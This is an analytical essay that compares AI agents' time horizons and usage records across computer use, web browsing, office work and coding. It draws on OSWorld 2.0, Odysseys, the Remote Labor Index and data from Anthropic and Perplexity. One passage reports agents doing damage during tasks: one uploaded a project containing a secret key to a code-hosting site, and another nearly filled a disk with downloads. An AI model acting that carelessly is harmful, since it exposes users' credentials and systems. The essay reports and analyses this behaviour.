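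OSWorld 2.0 provides the on-screen tasks of an hour or more needed to test the forecast for 2027. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, which resembles the invoice job, the agent must file an expense claim in an old web portal, following rules in a PDF. It has to match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

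When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Their partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint an agent satisfies, were 54.8% and 49.5%. A task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of satisfying each one, it would complete a whole task less than once in ten million attempts. The satisfied checkpoints must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, which the agent completes, while it leaves others far from finished. A firm could make good use of such an agent if it knew in advance which tasks the agent would complete.

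Agents lost track of constraints in their instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Few of the failures came from clicking or coding. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. These results are evidence of a capability limit rather than missing access, because the benchmark gives the agent the accounts and files it needs and a simulated user who answers questions.

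A completion score also leaves out damage an agent does along the way, which could be a reason to restrict its access even if it completes its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site without noticing that a file in it contained a secret key. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio after seeing that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left.

Price was another obstacle at launch, separate from the three limits. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. For a task requiring 1.6 hours of human work, a person paid less than about $220 an hour would have been cheaper, even if it had cost nothing to identify the failed attempts.

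Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. If every task is assumed to take the median 1.6 hours, Opus 4.8's overall score implies a rough horizon of about 20 minutes with a slope of 0.6, or about 9 minutes with the slope of 0.4 that the original OSWorld results suggested. Both estimates are far shorter than the typical task in the test, so they depend heavily on the assumed curve.

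### Whether computer use is still two years behind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives far higher figures for the same benchmark, 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably include partial credit, because 65.7% would be moderately higher than GPT-5.5's partial-credit score but five times its full-completion rate.

Whether the two-year lag has held depends on the difference. Among the Claude models tested in June, full completion rose by about 0.9 points for each extra point of partial score. If that relation continues, a partial score of 72.6% corresponds to completing about 37% of tasks. The table compares the resulting horizons with those given by the two rules from the 2025 comparison, a constant lag of two years and a constant ratio of 40 to 100. It uses slopes of 0.4 and 0.6, and takes the software horizon as 16 hours in June and 40 hours in September.

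| | Constant two-year lag | Constant ratio | Estimate from OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 to 6 minutes | 10 to 24 minutes | 9 to 20 minutes |
| September 2026, if Astra's score is partial | about 17 minutes | 24 to 60 minutes | about 40 to 50 minutes |
| September 2026, if Astra's score is full completion | about 17 minutes | 24 to 60 minutes | 5 to 9 hours |

The lag predictions come from METR's software results two years earlier. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes. The September value is interpolated between that horizon and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

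The June figures suggest that computer-use horizons were two to four times longer than a two-year lag behind software would imply. Software horizons were growing so fast in 2024 that this difference amounts to only a few months, and computer use in June matched software's level 20 to 23 months earlier. If Astra's score is partial, the lag in September was still about 20 months, so the prediction has roughly held, with computer use slightly ahead of schedule, and the gap remains within the 40- to 100-fold range. An agent with a horizon of 40 to 50 minutes would have slightly less than an even chance of finishing the 56-minute invoice job. The earlier forecast put that level at February 2027.

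If OpenAI counted only fully completed tasks, the lag has shrunk to between seven and ten months and the prediction was wrong. The first reading is more likely, but a single unclear score is weak evidence of a trend.

Differences in set-up make later scores even harder to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system whose agent can run shell commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas the main official baselines typically rely on the screen alone. It also uses a different model from the official runs to play the user and to grade the parts that require a model as judge. Such a system could score higher because it has better tools, even if the model has not improved.

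The boundary between computer use and software is also unclear within the official runs. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. This approach worked well on tasks with structured data and less well when a constraint appeared only on the screen.

### Web browsing

Tests of web browsing report scores rather than time horizons. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks on the live internet, many of them drawn from the browsing histories of 248 people in the United States and Britain. An AI judge marks each task against about six criteria. Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, met every criterion on 44.5% of tasks and an average of 68.9% of the criteria. An older type of judge, which gives one verdict on the whole attempt, passed 37.0% of tasks. The criterion-based verdicts were more accurate, agreeing with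 human markers about 93% of the time, compared with about 75% for the single verdicts.

Odysseys grades difficulty by the number of steps and websites, whereas METR measures how long a person needs for one connected piece of work. One of the easier Odysseys tasks is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a shop has a casserole dish in light green, and find a video on installing a dishwasher part. METR would not count these largely unrelated errands as one long task, just as it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Harder Odysseys tasks are more connected, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums with a real game at each. Because Odysseys mixes the two kinds of task, its scores can't be placed on METR's scale.

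Odysseys also leaves out much of what makes office work on the web difficult to delegate. Jang and colleagues screened browsing sessions for login requirements, among other criteria. This is sensible for a public benchmark, but most work in accounting, banking or personnel systems begins with a login, so an agent could do well on Odysseys and still be unable to open a firm's supplier records.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on web work that consists mainly of waiting. It has 100 tasks on copies of ten popular applications. In one, for example, the agent watches a jobs page and applies when a suitable post appears. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it keeps watching. Agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks across three models and two sets of tools.

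The choice of tool had a large effect even with the same model. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% at $4.65 each if it could only pause for a fixed time. With a tool that woke it when a page changed in a specified way, it completed 69% at $0.48 each. One would expect such a gain from changing the software around the model where integration is the limit. The 40 minutes are how long the agent must watch, and a person could do other things meanwhile, so these results don't give a time horizon either.

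Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents also fall well short of human performance on a newer test of long workflows across six environments, including phones, desktop computers and the web.

### Cybersecurity

METR's software figure partly covers cybersecurity, because its suite includes cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates separate horizons for cyber work. It uses an 80% success rate, so its figures look much shorter than METR's headline numbers, which use 50%, for the same ability. With a slope of 0.6, a one-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to about five hours at 50%, or about ten hours if the model's curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's.

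Doubling times are easier to compare than horizon lengths because the conversion factor between 50% and 80% horizons cancels out if the slope stays the same. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks. If a cyber horizon at 80% grows faster than METR's at 50%, that would therefore suggest faster progress in cyber work. A shorter cyber horizon at 80% would not by itself show that agents are weaker there.

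OpenAI also reports that Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on the horizon, because the logistic curve reaches 100% only for a model with an infinite horizon. The limit depends on how long the tasks take people. Weak ability does not seem to explain agents' limited use in cybersecurity, and developers' restrictions on access may matter more.

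### Office and freelance work

Two tests of office and freelance work came out within about a month of each other in 2025 and gave nearly opposite impressions. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in fields including manufacturing, government, finance and sales. Professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a report or making a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

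The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including product animations, architectural designs and video games. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

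The tests have different standards for success. A grader in GDPval chooses between two documents, and the model gets credit for a tie even if both have faults. A client needs a complete product that works, so one missing file or a character whose face changes halfway through an animation can be enough for the client to reject it. If a project has ten necessary parts and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time, though a grader comparing the parts one by one would see good work in nine cases out of ten. The same effect appears in OSWorld 2.0, where Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the credit but finished only a fifth of the tasks.

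The two tests also involve different kinds of work. GDPval tasks come with the necessary files and mostly end in a document, which suits language models. Many of the freelance projects end in video, sound or three-dimensional designs, so the agent has to use specialised programs and check the result by eye or ear. The contrast therefore partly reflects what the agents had to produce, as well as the standard used to judge it. For the invoices, the client's standard is the relevant one, because a wrongly paid bill is a problem for the supplier even if the rest of the batch is neat.

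Neither result gives a usable horizon. GDPval's win rate compares the quality of a model's work with a person's, and a model could tie with experts on half of the tasks at every length. The Remote Labor Index records how long each project took, but a score of 2.5% is too low to convert because the result depends heavily on the assumed slope of METR's curve. If every project took the median time, the horizon would be 9 seconds with a slope of 0.3 and 83 minutes with a slope of 1.2.

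These launch results also come from 2025 models, and newer models do much better on related work. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks such as budgeting and finding a flat, and that Astra scores 80%. About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and a plan can score well against a list of criteria but be useless because of one omission. Even so, the rise is large enough that the 2.5% is not a good description of agents in late 2026.

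### What tests leave out, even in software

Automatic tests also miss problems in software, the domain with the longest horizons. The drop that METR found when people judged agents' work as a whole comes from a 2025 trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed was good enough for a maintainer to add to the project unchanged. The code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly organised. METR estimated that even passing solutions needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

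The trial was small and the model is old, but it shows how an agent can have a long horizon and still leave a person in charge. A solution that saves two-thirds of a developer's time is worth having, but the developer still has to read, understand and repair it. Usage records would show both heavy use of the agent and frequent human involvement, and neither would mean that people were wasting its abilities.

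More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used records of the company's own researchers to estimate how often coding agents finish real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The horizon reported for Astra on METR's tasks, a working week, is 18 times as long.

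A gap this large within software is a reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of what a firm can delegate, though it doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is wrong. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and in its repository trial outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, work that takes them 2.2 hours could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. The difference in familiarity with the code could then explain most or all of the gap.

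The OpenAI figures also bear on Naam's claim that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than METR's. The same calculation puts the 50% horizon in March at about 51 minutes, so it doubled roughly every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon grew from about 13 minutes to just 16, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Naam bases his strongest comparison on the 80% figures, from June to October, and this calculation gives it some support.

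The 80% values are uncertain, though, because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks much shorter than those at either point. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the figures, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If staff began to delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

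Agents' success rates varied greatly between kinds of work at the same company. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring model training and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks in launching training runs, 29% in building environments to train or test models, and 25% in writing the code that runs finished models for users. All of these would normally count as software or AI research. A manager who knew only the average would delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the work on code that runs finished models.

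In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still did so many tasks that were well within AI models' measured time horizons. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, and models with a one-hour horizon could already write good ones, but people still wrote their own. Epoch AI explained this partly by noting that horizons differ between domains and are shorter when a task requires high reliability. To illustrate the difference between domains, it cited a calculation that computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess.

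Epoch AI also argues that real tasks come in bundles. Its researcher went through emails he had received and asked what would have stopped an AI from answering them. To answer one about a possible job, the AI would have needed to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To answer another, it would have needed to know what he and a colleague had said about a project in conversation. Writing the reply is a short task that a model can do, but it depends on facts and preferences that nobody has written down. Dividing a job into smaller pieces doesn't remove the problem, because each piece depends on what happened in the others.

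This is mostly an integration limit, in the sense used for the invoices, and some of it is easy to fix. A firm can give an agent access to a calendar in minutes. To give it everything a colleague picks up in meetings, the firm might have to record them, which raises privacy and security questions unrelated to the model. For example, a clerk might pay a supplier late because the two firms agreed to it by telephone. An agent that didn't know about the call would mistakenly pay the invoice on time, even if it had a time horizon of a week.

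## Usage records of where agents act

Usage records show which tasks people give agents, even when the agents lack some of what a colleague would know. The most widely quoted records come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls. People could take that figure to mean that most agent use is coding, that coding agents get the most autonomy, or that coding has the highest rate of use per worker. These are separate claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells a popular coding agent and studies its own customers.

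### Software's share of agents' actions

Outside software, Anthropic found agents used in business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each with no more than a few percent of tool calls. Together these five fields make up perhaps a fifth of the total, so many of the calls not counted as software must belong to other fields or be ones that Claude could not classify. The title of The Decoder's article on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is an overstatement, because up to half of the actions took place outside software, though they were thinly spread.

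Most of the actions looked safe. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. It judged only 0.8% of all the calls irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

These averages reflect software more than any other domain because so many of the calls come from it. If every irreversible action were outside software, the rate there would be about 1.6%. A low rate per action can also add up over a long task. An agent with a 0.8% chance of an irreversible action at each step would have a 55% chance of taking at least one in 100 steps. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers, where every reply is irreversible, and may never occur in others, such as editing files.

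### From actions to tasks

Counting tool calls gives more weight to work with many small steps, so software's share of tasks may be much smaller than its share of calls. If a coding task takes 50 calls and any other task takes 10, then 500 coding calls complete 10 tasks, while 500 other calls complete 50. Coding would then make up half of the calls but only one-sixth of the tasks.

The table repeats the calculation for other ratios. It also includes a field that has 4% of the calls (as an example of "a few percent") and whose tasks take the ordinary number of calls.

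| Calls per coding task, compared with other tasks | Coding's share of tasks | Share of tasks in a field with 4% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 4% |
| 2 times as many | 33% | 5% |
| 5 times as many | 17% | 7% |
| 10 times as many | 9% | 7% |

Coding is still ahead of the smaller field unless coding tasks take more than 12 times as many calls. It loses its majority if they take any more calls than other tasks. The records are therefore much stronger evidence that coding is ahead of each of the five named fields than that it makes up half of what people delegate.

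Neither count measures the amount of work. A better measure would weight each task by how long it would take a person. In the January report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimates that software requests in its chat product would take a professional 3.3 hours on average, against 3.1 hours for all requests. If the same is true of agents' tasks, coding takes more calls mainly because its steps are smaller, and its share of calls overstates its share of the work.

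### Other counts of Anthropic's API traffic

The Economic Index sorts API records by the occupation that normally does the task. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, rose from 44% of records in August 2025 to 46% in November. Office and administrative support tasks rose by three percentage points to 13%. Another chapter of the January report gives the two shares as 52% and 15%, so the percentages seem to depend on which records Anthropic includes. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for one in ten records.

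In its March report, which covers February 2026, Anthropic (2026) writes that the computer and mathematical share of API traffic had grown by 14% since August. If that means 14% of the original 44%, the share had reached about 50%.

These figures seem to confirm the tool-call study, but they have the same bias. A record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. According to the March report, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier then labels as distinct tasks. Fixing one bug might produce a record for reading the error message, another for changing the code and a third for running the tests. When developers move from the chat product to Claude Code, as many have, the number of coding records rises even if the developers finish no more work. API records can also include requests for which Claude only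 writes text, so some may not be agents' work.

Coding's lead also looks less secure when compared with a broader category. In November, computer and mathematical tasks had about 3.5 times as many records as office and administrative support. If a coding task typically produced more than 3.5 times as many records as an office task, Anthropic's API customers were giving Claude more office tasks than coding tasks. Office work was also growing faster, by about 30% in three months compared with 5% for computing.

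Individual office uses still made up very small shares of API records in November. Writing personalised sales emails to strangers accounted for 0.47%, drafting replies to business emails for 0.28%, and building and maintaining invoice-processing systems for 0.24%. The invoice category overlaps with software. A firm that has an agent write a program to read its invoices has automated part of a clerk's job, but the agent's work was coding. Some of software's large share may therefore be work that agents did for other fields by writing code.

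Sales outreach at least doubled its share of API traffic in the three months to February, as did automated trading and market monitoring. These shares started small, so their growth is a poor guide to how large these uses will become, but it does show that firms outside software were building automated workflows as well as trying out chatbots.

### Use per worker

About 4% of US workers have computer or mathematical jobs. In a later Economic Index report, Anthropic attributes roughly 30% of Claude usage to these occupations, about 7.5 times their share of employment. Their share of API usage is 46%, which is 11.5 times their share of employment. Management accounts for 7% of jobs and 4% of Claude sessions, a ratio of about 0.6.

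These ratios compare shares of tasks with shares of workers, so they don't show how much programmers use Claude. A sales manager who asks for a script to clean up a customer list adds to the count of computing tasks but doesn't have a computing job. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, people reported their own occupations, which avoids this problem. Roughly 30% of about 9,700 respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, again about 7.5 times their share of employment. Managers made up 23%, or 3.3 times their share of employment. Managers evidently use Claude a lot, but mostly for work other than management.

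The survey's respondents are not representative of workers, or even of Claude's users. Anthropic invited a random sample of users, but people chose whether to respond, and the analysis excludes those with little recent activity. Enthusiasts are probably over-represented as a result, and many of them may be programmers. Still, selection would have to be very strong to produce a ratio of 7.5 by itself.

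Leaving out hobbies and homework would make software's share of chat conversations larger, so hobby projects do not explain the concentration either. In the January report, 64% of software requests in chat were for work, compared with 46% of all conversations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of chat conversations. If 64% of those were also for work, they would account for about 47% of work conversations.

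The same pattern appears across US states. States with a 1% larger share of computer and mathematical workers have 0.36% more Claude usage per person, and differences in this share account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in usage between states. This relationship implies that a state with double the share would have about 28% more usage per person. The correlation can't separate the workers' own use from other features of their states, such as higher incomes or more office jobs.

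Anthropic's data supports the claim about use per worker best of the three, because that claim holds for people as well as for tasks. The data does not show why programmers use agents more. It may be because agents are good at coding, or because programmers try new software early and can set it up themselves.

### Autonomy inside coding

The best-known evidence of the extent of agent autonomy in software is that the longest turns in Claude Code, about one in a thousand, grew to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th also changed little. Anthropic points out that new users, who tend to be cautious, were joining quickly. Their short turns could have hidden an increase among established users.

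Newcomers let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Some of this increase comes from the default settings, which require approval of every action until the user changes them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though these are unusually expert users working with their own company's product.

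People also supervise complex work less closely. A person was apparently involved in 87% of API calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler, compared with 73% overall. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, and that complex tasks probably come from experienced users. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which makes up for some of the missing supervision if it asks at the right moments.

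Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, about half a working week. This suggests that coding autonomy has become routine, though the figure doesn't show how much of that time the agent was working alone.

### Autonomy outside coding

Unlike these figures, Anthropic's scores for tool calls compare coding with other fields, and they don't show coding agents getting the most autonomy. The table gives some of the kinds of action Anthropic lists as high in autonomy or risk, with Claude's average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

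| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Coding tasks range from low to high on the scale. Small changes to code score 3 to 4, about the same as restaurant reservations. Entering machine-learning models in data science competitions and sorting customer service requests both score above 6. In the January report, chats about software development and personal life management have similar autonomy scores, about 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

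The type of output a user asks for seems to affect how much autonomy Claude gets more than the field does. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, people leave the most decisions to Claude when they ask for an app, a website, a game or a presentation, and the fewest when they ask for a calculation or a translation, where the request largely determines the answer. Most kinds of output also involve more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat.

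Monitoring email takes little skill, and an agent can do it very independently because it only raises alerts. Deploying a bug fix takes far more skill, but an error could bring down a live website. If high stakes limit autonomy, we would expect deployment to have the lower autonomy score, as it does, even though agents are most capable in software. But the comparison is only suggestive, because someone who orders a deployment has already made the main decision, which leaves the agent less to decide whatever the risk. Anthropic also picked these actions because they were extreme, and some of the trades may have been simulations.

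The longest recorded runs are in software, but that may only reflect where Anthropic can measure them. In the API records, an agent that watches a company's inbox all night would appear as thousands of separate actions, so it is unproven that coding agents get the most autonomy. They clearly get a lot, but Anthropic's scores suggest that some simpler agents in other fields get at least as much per action.

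### Observed and theoretical exposure

Usage shares alone do not show whether agents could do more in fields where people rarely use them. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* comes closest to matching capability with use, by comparing the tasks in each occupation that language models could speed up with the tasks people already use Claude for.

The capability side, called theoretical exposure, uses ratings Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also require extra software, and 0 otherwise.

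To measure the other side, observed exposure, Anthropic first checks whether a feasible task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task that people fully automate gets full weight, and one they do with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages these weights across the occupation's tasks, counting each task in proportion to the time it takes. Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week entering invoices, 30% answering suppliers' emails and 20% on phone calls. If firms automate the invoices, use Claude to help with the emails and never use it for the calls, the clerk's observed exposure is 50 + 15 + 0, or 65%.

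Computer and mathematical occupations, where people use Claude most, have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. The gap overstates how much work people do without AI, because tasks they do together with Claude count only half. An occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but always as a helper, would have an observed exposure of 50%.

How much language models could theoretically speed up work in a field evidently does not determine how much people use them there. Office and administrative occupations have a theoretical exposure of 90%, almost the same as computing, yet computing had 3.5 times as many API records as office support. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) also lists business and finance among the fields with the highest theoretical coverage, but finance had no more than a few percent of agents' tool calls.

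The ratings are too generous to show that agents are capable enough for office work and held back only by integration or stakes. They measure whether a model could save half of a person's time on a task, which is much less than finishing the task alone. They also describe the models of early 2023 and assume that someone will build any extra software the task needs. Much office work takes place on screen, where agents' time horizons are far shorter than in software work. An agent could therefore usefully help with 90% of a clerk's tasks and still fail at most of them when left alone.

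Anthropic lists model limitations among the possible reasons for the gap, along with legal constraints, software requirements and the need for people to verify the work. Its example is authorising drug refills and sending the prescription details to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues rate this task as fully feasible for a language model, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. Writing the message is easy, but the task also requires legal authority, access to the patient's record and someone accountable for mistakes.

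Only 3% of observed usage falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged infeasible, while 68% falls on tasks they rated as ones a model could speed up alone. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and lifeguards, have no observed exposure. Capability, as these ratings measure it, affects whether people use AI for a task much more than how often they use it.

The contrast between software and office work is even weaker when single occupations are compared. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%, so by this measure Claude covers almost as much of their job as of a programmer's. Data entry keyers mainly read source documents and enter the data, which is close to what the clerk with the invoices does.

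This is compatible with software's large share of traffic because observed exposure measures breadth of use. Once a task appears often enough to count, further use does not raise the measure. A few office jobs have almost the same breadth of use as programming, but far less volume. The result suggests that some firms have already automated this kind of invoice work, so whatever keeps the invoices with a particular clerk probably does not apply to every firm.

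### Perplexity's browser agent

Records from outside Anthropic look very different. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025 with an agent that can click, fill in forms and act in programs such as email. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified all the agent requests of 100,000 users up to October. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, so this is again a company studying its own customers.

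Computer programming made up only 3.7% of the requests. Coursework made up 12.9%, shopping for goods 8.9%, editing documents and forms 7.8%, managing accounts 7.4% and email 5.7%. The study counts each request once, however many clicks it takes, so it avoids the inflation in counts of tool calls, where one request can be counted many times.

The low figure for programming partly reflects the product. Programmers have better tools than a browser, and the study doesn't count running code as an agent's action unless the agent also controls the browser or an outside program. The study also excludes business customers, and 55% of the requests were personal, while 30% were professional. Even if every programming request had been professional, programming would have made up only about 12% of professional requests. Comet's data probably underst

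ate coding's share of all agent use, just as data from Anthropic's API probably overstate it.

Yang and colleagues also inferred users' occupations from their requests. The last column compares use per worker by dividing each group's share of agent requests by its share of Comet users.

| Occupation | Share of users | Share of agent requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 7.2% | 10.5% | 1.46 |
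| Management and entrepreneurship | 6.5% | 9.0% | 1.38 |
| Software development and engineering | 13.0% | 15.4% | 1.18 |
| Financial services | 10.0% | 8.6% | 0.86 |
| Healthcare and human services | 4.9% | 3.3% | 0.67 |

Among people who already had Comet, marketers and managers used the agent more than software engineers did. But compared with the whole workforce, digital technology workers, a group that includes software engineers, were overrepresented. They made 29.6% of the agent requests, while computer and mathematical jobs employ 4% of US workers, a ratio of about 7. The occupational groups don't match exactly and Comet's users live all over the world, but the ratio is close to the 7.5 in Anthropic's data.

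Technology workers used Comet's agent heavily, though people rarely used it for coding. Their most common requests included help with exercises, searching for products and editing documents. At least part of the high rate of use per worker seems to come from who these workers are rather than how well agents write code. Comet's early users probably exaggerate this effect. People who got access at the July launch each made about nine times as many agent requests as those who joined in October, when it was open to anyone.

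Comet's records also show that people asked the agent to search more often than to book travel or send email. Among requests about flights and transport, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. For lodging, the figures were 93% and 5.5%. About half of email requests involved searching or filtering messages, while 10% involved sending one. These gaps are consistent with people delegating less when mistakes are more serious, since a wrong booking costs money and a bad search does little harm. They don't measure caution directly, though, because people search for flights far more often than they book them even without an agent.

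### Whether the concentration extends beyond Anthropic

Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Because GitHub is open to users of any provider's agent, this growth probably extends well beyond Anthropic's customers. GitHub's records cover only software, so they can't show whether agent use is growing faster or more slowly in other fields.

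Anthropic's figure of one-half does not hold for Comet, and neither product is representative of all agents. If tasks were split evenly between services like Anthropic's API and services like Comet, coding would make up about 10% of all tasks assuming coding tasks take five times as many calls as others, or about 27% assuming they take the same number. The actual share depends on how people divide their work between products, and determining it would require counts from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in the same unit. The claim that most agent use is coding is therefore the weakest of the three if use is measured in tasks. It is more plausible if use is measured in actions, because coding agents take so many actions.

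Comet's usage also shows that people can find an agent useful even if its time horizon is short. Horizons for computer and web use were only a minute or two in mid-2025, but people still gave Comet's agent a wide range of work, most of it short, such as finding a product, changing an account setting or unsubscribing from a mailing list. Short horizons limit the size of the tasks that people can delegate, but not the number. For example, a clerk could have used such an agent to look up missing supplier addresses many times a day while still entering every invoice by hand.

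## Comparisons that hold the task, the model or the firm fixed

Software differs from office work in several ways that could each raise its share of agent use. Agents have longer time horizons in software, programmers' tools already give agents access, people can check code by running it, and programmers try new tools early. Usage records can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two domains. They also don't show why a clerk would have an agent look up addresses but not enter invoices.

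A better comparison holds one thing fixed while another varies. Anthropic has published data that allow four such comparisons: by task length, by product, by user, and by department within one firm. None is an experiment, because nobody assigned the tasks, products or users at random. The data also come from the company that sells the products.

### Success by task length in real use

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic analyzed a million chats and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Anthropic averaged the results for each kind of task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and fitted a straight line to the averages.

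In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell much more slowly, and extending the trend line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Anthropic compares these figures with a METR horizon of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released before the data were collected. The models therefore seem to succeed on longer tasks in real use than in METR's tests.

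User correction could produce the whole gap between chat and the API. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each hour's worth of work right, and a task succeeds only if all of it is right. If nobody intervenes, the chance of success falls to 50% at about 6.6 hours. If a user notices half of the errors and asks for one more attempt at each, the 50% point moves to about 12 hours. If the user notices 90% of them, it moves to about 36 hours, or 5.5 times the original figure. Anthropic's 19-hour figure for chat is 5.4 times its figure for the API. The 19 hours therefore describes a person and a model working together, and the person may be doing a good deal of the work.

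The API figure has the opposite problem. A record from the middle of a session may look like a failure only because the job is unfinished.

The choice of tasks also affects both figures. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose their own. Suppose a model completes 80% of the ten-hour tasks that suit it and 20% of those that don't, and both kinds are equally common. A test that drew tasks at random would record a 50% success rate. Users who had learned to bring nine suitable tasks for every unsuitable one would record 74%. Users have more reason to be selective about long tasks, which take more effort to set up, so selection probably raises success rates more for long tasks and flattens the line. Anthropic points out that selection could also hide progress, because people may give a better model harder work.

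When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, small errors in judging success change the 50% time horizon a lot. If typical lengths at the two ends of the API data are half an hour and six hours, the drop from 60% to 45% corresponds to a slope of about 0.17 on METR's curve, compared with about 0.6 in METR's tests. At a slope of 0.17, overestimating success by five percentage points would more than double the horizon. API records average 1.7 hours of human work and a 49% success rate, but the line for the API data is above 50% at that length, probably because it gives rare kinds of task as much weight as common ones.

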